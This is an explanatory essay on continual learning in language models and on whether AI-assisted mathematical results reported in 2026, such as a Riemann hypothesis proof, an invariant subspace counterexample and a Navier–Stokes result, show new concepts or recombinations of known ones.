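Larger models can learn more from a prompt than talkie can, but they still did this poorly at the start of 2026. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have learned in training, averaging about 10,000 tokens each. Some described the laws of an invented country or a new programming language, and others contained experimental data. Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks based on this material, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

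A model that didn't see the material solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the models did learn something from their prompts. The scores may make the models look worse than they were. Each task had about 17 marking criteria, and a model that met each one 90% of the time would meet them all only about 17% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

The models scored lowest, at 11.8%, on tasks where they had to find laws in data or work within a simulated world. This is roughly what Byrnes would expect, because these tasks require a model to work out something the prompt doesn't state. But Dou and colleagues also found that many failures came from ignoring the material. A model that overlooks a rule might understand it if someone pointed it out, so these failures don't show that the concepts were too deep for it. Developers have also released several generations of models since GPT-5.1.

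### Moving knowledge into the weights

A system can change its weights while it is in use instead of relying on its prompt. In *test-time training*, the system trains on the material or problem it is working on, as TTT-Discover does during a search. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has updated its own model from users' coding sessions as often as every five hours.

A common way to make such updates cheaper is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It leaves a grid of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

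$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$, which limits both the resources an update requires and how much it can change.

Doc-to-LoRA, presented by Sakana AI in February 2026, avoids most of the training for each new document. It uses a second network, trained in advance, to generate the adapter almost immediately. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't consider it real continual learning. His argument about layers could also apply to the second network, since its weights are fixed when it reads the document. Doc-to-LoRA might store new facts very well and still fail on a book full of unfamiliar concepts.

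*Context distillation* works differently. A model first answers questions $q$ with some material $c$ in its prompt. Training then adjusts its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ so that it gives similar answers without the material, by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c,q)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q)\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of predictions. If the prompt says that a company's offices close at 4 p.m. on Fridays, the trained model should answer questions about Friday afternoon correctly without being reminded.

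Repeating this could get around the limit on layers. In the invented example, a model could work out the first six levels of linear algebra from its prompt and train them into its weights. It would then have most of its 60 layers free for the next six levels. Byrnes's argument about imitation doesn't rule out this kind of system.

The difficulty is making sure the model's conclusions are correct before training on them. If it misunderstood the first chapter, it would carry the mistake into every later one. Even a reliable check may not be enough. One of Lin's models lost almost all its success at programming during training, even though a program checked every answer.

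### Forgetting less and building more

New training can also damage old knowledge, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a network that predicts $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ might have learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), using $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. If it is then trained to output 0 for the input (1, 1), the smallest change to the weights that works is to lower both by 0.5, but the network then outputs 0.5 for (1, 0). If the new input had been (0, 1), training would not have changed $w_1$, and the output for (1, 0) would still be 1.

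In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that forgetting has become a smaller problem than many people expected. Wider networks forget less, partly because their changes for different tasks overlap less. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, especially in larger models. Even when a network seems to have forgotten a task, its inner layers often keep much of the relevant information, and retraining the output layers can recover the skill.

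Lampinen also points out that developers train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. This is good evidence against complete forgetting, but a stage can still remove some of what came earlier. For example, fine-tuning removed most of the variety from the answers of one version of Olmo 3. A system that learned for years would go through many more stages, and small losses could add up. It would also have to avoid *loss of plasticity*, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning new things.

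Lampinen thinks models are weakest at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. Someone who knows hundreds of mathematical concepts will usually learn another one faster, and learning it may also improve their understanding of some old ones. Models have trained on a huge number of tasks but don't learn new fields as efficiently as that might suggest. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example of poor transfer. A model with 14 billion weights and no pretraining on language learned to write coherent solutions to competition mathematics problems, but training on mathematics didn't carry over to a programming test, nor did training on code carry over to mathematics.

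Notes, retrieved documents and context distillation can each carry some knowledge from one task to the next. None of them obviously solves the whole problem, because a prompt can hold only so many notes and developers can't distill every conversation. Lampinen thinks a combination might still be enough, especially as smaller models become more capable and take less compute to update. If not, developers may have to remove the sharp boundary between learning in the prompt and learning in the weights. Brains also have different learning systems, but theirs work over overlapping periods, from milliseconds to a lifetime.

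Lampinen doesn't think any particular achievement necessarily requires continual learning. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still find something new in it.

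## Do AI discoveries use new ideas or recombine old ones?

In 2026, AI systems helped solve several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The systems can't have memorized the answers, because nobody had found them. But a new answer doesn't always need a new concept. A proof can combine two known theorems, or apply a familiar tool in a way nobody had tried. More rarely, it introduces a concept that mathematicians go on to use elsewhere. Sceptics mainly doubt that models can introduce such concepts.

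An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May shows that old tools can produce a new result. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

### A bound on the primes

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average pattern. It states that all of these zeros, which are complex numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood family.

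*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains how the proof turns this into a question about sums over primes. One such sum is

$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)\,y$$

where $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of the prime $p$ and zero otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. If the hypothesis is true, $G(y)$ stays within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of $\log 2\pi$, which is 1.84. For $y=10$, the sum comes to 1.86. The difference is 0.02, and the limit is 0.15.

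A zero with a real part of 0.75 would make $G(y)$ swing up and down by an amount that grows like $y^{0.75}$. Ignoring constants, this would be about 1,000 times $\sqrt{y}$ when $y$ is a trillion. Because the swings go both ways, the proof only needs to rule out the upward ones. It does this with an upper limit on combinations of such sums, over long ranges of $y$ that start as far out as one likes. No zero can then have a real part above 1/2. A known symmetry pairs every zero whose real part is below 1/2 with one whose real part is above it, so there are no zeros below 1/2 either.

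Proving the upper limit is the hard part. Alpöge described the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's method, which proves an easier version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method gets a much tighter limit by using *multiplicity*, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a zero. A polynomial of degree 100 can have up to 100 zeros, but only ten if it vanishes ten times at each. Mathematicians find the multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

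The proof replaces multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift substitutes for some of the multiplicity. According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude suggested using about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for primes up to $X$, which is about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

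### Familiar tools in an unfamiliar arrangement

Most parts of the proof were already known. Besides theta lifts, it uses Galois representations and bounds related to Iwasawa theory, both standard in modern number theory. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarizes number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. This is roughly what we would expect from Demski's deductive closure, since few people could keep so much of the literature in mind at once.

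The very long chain of lifts is the best candidate for a new idea. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that a proof would probably need either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between separate areas (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof seems to make such a connection. Whether the chain also starts a new type of mathematics depends on what others can do with it.

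Few people could judge this at first. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the accompanying announcement read "like it was written by an insane person".

On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length, as Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Such a large reduction could mean that the new version contains powerful concepts, like multiplication in the shopkeeper example, or that the first version contained a lot of waste. Alpöge admitted that his code was full of garbage, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026).

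Mathematicians could find out which by listing the definitions in the short version that don't appear in earlier work, then counting how often the proof uses each one. A new definition that shortens the proof by thousands of lines across many separate steps would be a good candidate for a concept, while one that appears in a single step would be more like a label.

People have made faster progress with the end of the argument than with its core. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft written with three AI systems, reduces the upper limit to 13 statements that it leaves unproved. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short route to the hypothesis by checking an average only at fourth powers, such as 16, 81 and 256, but it also leaves out the hardest arithmetic. The chain of lifts belongs to this unexplained part, so judging how new it is will probably take longer.

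### How much the mathematician contributed

As a student, Alpöge learned any tool he thought might one day help with this problem. He wrote that he guided Claude to the right setting by analogy with a simpler case, and that Claude then moved far ahead of him. The timeline that Mowshowitz cites begins on October 6, with an OpenAI result that used a determinant based on Stepanov's method, and ends on November 16. So a result from OpenAI's AI helped Alpöge and Claude, another company's AI, reach a much bigger one within six weeks.

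Later results built on earlier ones and still surprised experts, which is the kind of accumulation an open-ended learner needs. But a person recognized that OpenAI's result mattered and brought it to Claude, which fits Ruthenis's objection that people choose the good ideas. The objection fits less well with Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI couldn't have found the proof without Alpöge. He points to months of close collaboration with an exceptional mathematician. His conclusion is reasonable for this one case, and Quanta Magazine also thought the result seemed to need its human guide. His evidence that the proof is inelegant is weaker, because it relies on a length of 250,000 pages that Alpöge later said was a joke.

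Other results needed much less guidance. In an article that Torres summarizes, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. That month OpenAI's system also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from 1. Specialists have worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

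### An operator that leaves nothing fixed

On December 2, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem and credited the work to an internal research version of Claude. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

The problem is about operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. If an operator rotates ordinary space around an axis, every point on the axis stays on it, so the axis is an *invariant subspace*. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. A closed subspace contains every point that its members get arbitrarily close to. One example of a Hilbert space is the set of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum.

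An operator $T$ has no such subspace if it can get from any starting point to the neighborhood of any target. For every nonzero $x$, every $y$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there must be numbers $c_0,\dots,c_n$ with

$$\lVert c_0x+c_1Tx+\dots+c_nT^nx-y\rVert<\varepsilon$$

The simplest infinite operator fails this test. It shifts every entry of a list one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. Starting from (0, 1, 0, 0, …), it only produces lists that begin with zero, so no combination of them gets close to (1, 0, 0, 0, …). Claude's operator links many shifting blocks so that no starting list is limited in this way.

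Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) notes that Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces in the 1980s. They worked on Banach spaces, a broader class in which points have lengths but may not have angles between them. So people had already built counterexamples piece by piece, and shifts are among the first operators that students meet, but the way of linking the blocks was new.

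But the model did more than repeat the latest opinion. In 2023, Enflo and the mathematician Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Those papers may have been in the model's training text, and repeating their conclusion would have given the wrong answer.

This proof is also much easier to study than the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean files contain 3,753 lines, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation. Tao read the written proof line by line in a video of just over an hour and accepted it, according to Lausson (2026), in *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience*. The proof looks like a new construction made from familiar parts. The case for calling linked blocks a new concept will be stronger if other mathematicians use them to build operators for other purposes.

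### Ten thousand agents and a moving fluid

In September, OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can reach an infinite speed in a finite time. A simple equation shows what is at stake. Suppose a speed $u$ starts at 1 and changes according to

$$\frac{du}{dt}=u^2-\nu u$$

The first term makes the speed grow faster as it gets larger, and the second acts like friction. With no friction, $u$ becomes infinite at $t=1$. With $\nu=0.5$, friction delays this to about $t=1.39$, and with $\nu=2$ the speed falls toward zero. The balance between the two effects is far harder to analyze in the real equations, because speed varies from place to place.

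According to OpenAI's account, as Shepherd (2026) describes it in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, the company used an internal model and groups of agents that tried different versions of the problem. When one version gave a result about the related Euler equations, which leave out friction, the system fed it back into the search. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combined what the groups had learned. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. They reached a solution in 88 hours and spent another 17 writing and checking it in Lean.

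The first 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The system saved intermediate results and built on them, which fits the middle view better than the view that prediction alone is enough. But nobody has published a comparison with 10,000 agents each working alone, so the benefit of sharing results remains unknown.

The origin of the ideas is also in dispute. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a rival proof, and Buckmaster questioned whether their private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work. According to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, Alpöge and Buckmaster drew inspiration for their own result on the Euler equations from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and used language models heavily to get the details right. When people and models have worked on the same problem for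 months, it can be very hard to tell who had an idea first.

Even the finished proof may not reveal OpenAI's key idea. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with the result doesn't correspond to the written one. Someone who studies the written proof to learn how the model solved the problem could therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

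### Questions that people had already asked

All three problems were famous long before anyone built a language model, so the systems' developers knew that an answer would be worth having. Decades of papers had also described failed approaches and partial results. An open-ended learner would also have to find good questions that nobody has posed.

Claude came closest to this in August, with a result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic describes it as a by-product of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but recognized that it had found something else of value, offered to write up the findings, and recommended that a number theorist check them. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, one of them Alpöge, then worked out how the result related to earlier research.

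This is better evidence of judgement than a solution to a famous problem, because nobody had asked for that result. But it is a single case, and the result extended ideas mathematicians had already developed. A stronger test would be to give a model a broad field and no target, publish every question it chose to pursue, and count how many of them specialists took up within a year. Without the full list, people could pick out the few good questions afterwards, as Ruthenis suspects they do with ideas.

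### Predictions that missed

Almost everyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to last longer. In its August report on Claude's by-product, Scientific American wrote that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. It fell three months later. Mowshowitz and Williams collected these forecasts:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, in July 2026 | A proof in the 2040s |
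| Metaculus just before the announcement | A proof around 2035 |
| Terence Tao | An AI-assisted proof perhaps in 2050 |
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | A 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of the year |
| Claude | A 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days |

Some of these misses are worse than others. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the superforecasters may have judged well. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts. Claude had called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated, which suggests that being good at mathematics doesn't guarantee good judgement about what AI can do. But this is only one answer, and the model that gave it may not have been the one that worked on the proof.

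Forecasts about dates are also weak evidence of how models think. The sceptics made more specific claims. Mathematics is far from solved, but models now do well on problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, so Ruthenis's doubts about longer reasoning look much weaker than they did in 2025. Benson-Tilsen predicted that models wouldn't do insightful science on their own. That also looks less likely to be right, at least if mathematics counts as science, because a model is credited with the linked blocks, which are insightful by most standards.

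Benson-Tilsen also doubted that models would come up with many concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, and that prediction has held up better. The long chain of lifts and the way of linking blocks are only two examples, and mathematicians haven't had time to find out whether either is useful elsewhere.

In March, Byrnes remarked that mathematicians seemed to agree that models had produced no useful new conceptual frameworks. That was also a fair description at the time, but by December there were several candidates, and it was no longer safe to assume that mathematicians agreed. Still, it takes years to learn how useful a framework is. Linear algebra matters because people apply it to many different problems, from bridge design to web search, and a three-week-old proof is too new to be judged by how widely people use it.

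*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* argues that obscure theorems can stand in for new ideas. This fits the Riemann proof fairly well, but the claim is hard to test because human proofs rely on old theorems too, and nobody takes this as a sign that mathematicians lack new ideas. For a fair comparison, specialists would have to rate the novelty of AI and human proofs without knowing which were which.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", the move that astonished expert Go players when AlphaGo made it in 2016. Move 37 used an ordinary stone under the ordinary rules, and was original because of where AlphaGo put the stone. The comparison is apt in this respect, though Yates may not have intended it. A system can go well beyond human practice in this way without inventing a new kind of piece.

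### From proofs to AI research

Yudkowsky sees the Riemann hypothesis as a different kind of evidence from earlier successes. If a company tries 2,000 open problems and solves 100, those 100 may just be the ones that suit AI. That explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis poorly, because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky infers that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz), including AI research.

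The first part of this is persuasive, but the second depends on how well anyone can test AI research. Lean checks proofs mechanically, but the value of a new training method may become clear only after an expensive run, and a method that helps a small model can fail in a large one. Some parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, have fast, reliable tests. Others, such as choosing a research direction, require something closer to the judgement that Alpöge supplied. Williams allows that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

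### One success and many possible causes

These discoveries refute the idea that a system built on a language model can only repeat what people have written, but they don't show how much predicting human text contributed. The developers describe the models only as internal or research versions, without saying how much of the training text other models wrote, how much reinforcement learning followed, or which problems the models were trained on.

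Two invented cases show why the successes alone can't settle it. Suppose researchers could repeat the work on a proof many times, with the same search and the same mathematician:

| System | Success rate if pretraining does most of the work | Success rate if later training does |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 0.1% |
| Base model with reinforcement learning | 40% | 40% |

A published proof is one success from the bottom row, which is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The top row could, but nobody has tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis with a base model. A third row, for a network trained with reinforcement learning and no human text, would probably show a success rate of zero in both cases. That would show that pretraining is necessary, but not what it contributes.

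Human text most obviously contributes knowledge. A system that had never read about theta lifts could hardly have proposed a chain of them. But the original argument was that text also teaches a model how to think, and a proof full of known theorems can't show that, because the model might have learned to search through what it knew mainly from reinforcement learning.

The Riemann proof offers an unusually good opportunity to separate the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Alpöge worked with Claude over months and left a dated list of the main steps. Researchers could show the base model behind that version of Claude everything up to the moment before Claude suggested using about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, and measure how likely it was to make the same suggestion. They could then repeat this with the version trained by reinforcement learning.

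If the base model gave the suggestion a probability of 5% and the model after later training gave it 50%, pretraining would have supplied the idea and later training would have made it dependable. If the base model gave it a probability of one in a billion, that step would have come mostly from later training. Both models would have to predate November 20, because a later model's training data may include text about the answer. Anthropic is in the best position to run the test because it has the unreleased models and employs the mathematician.
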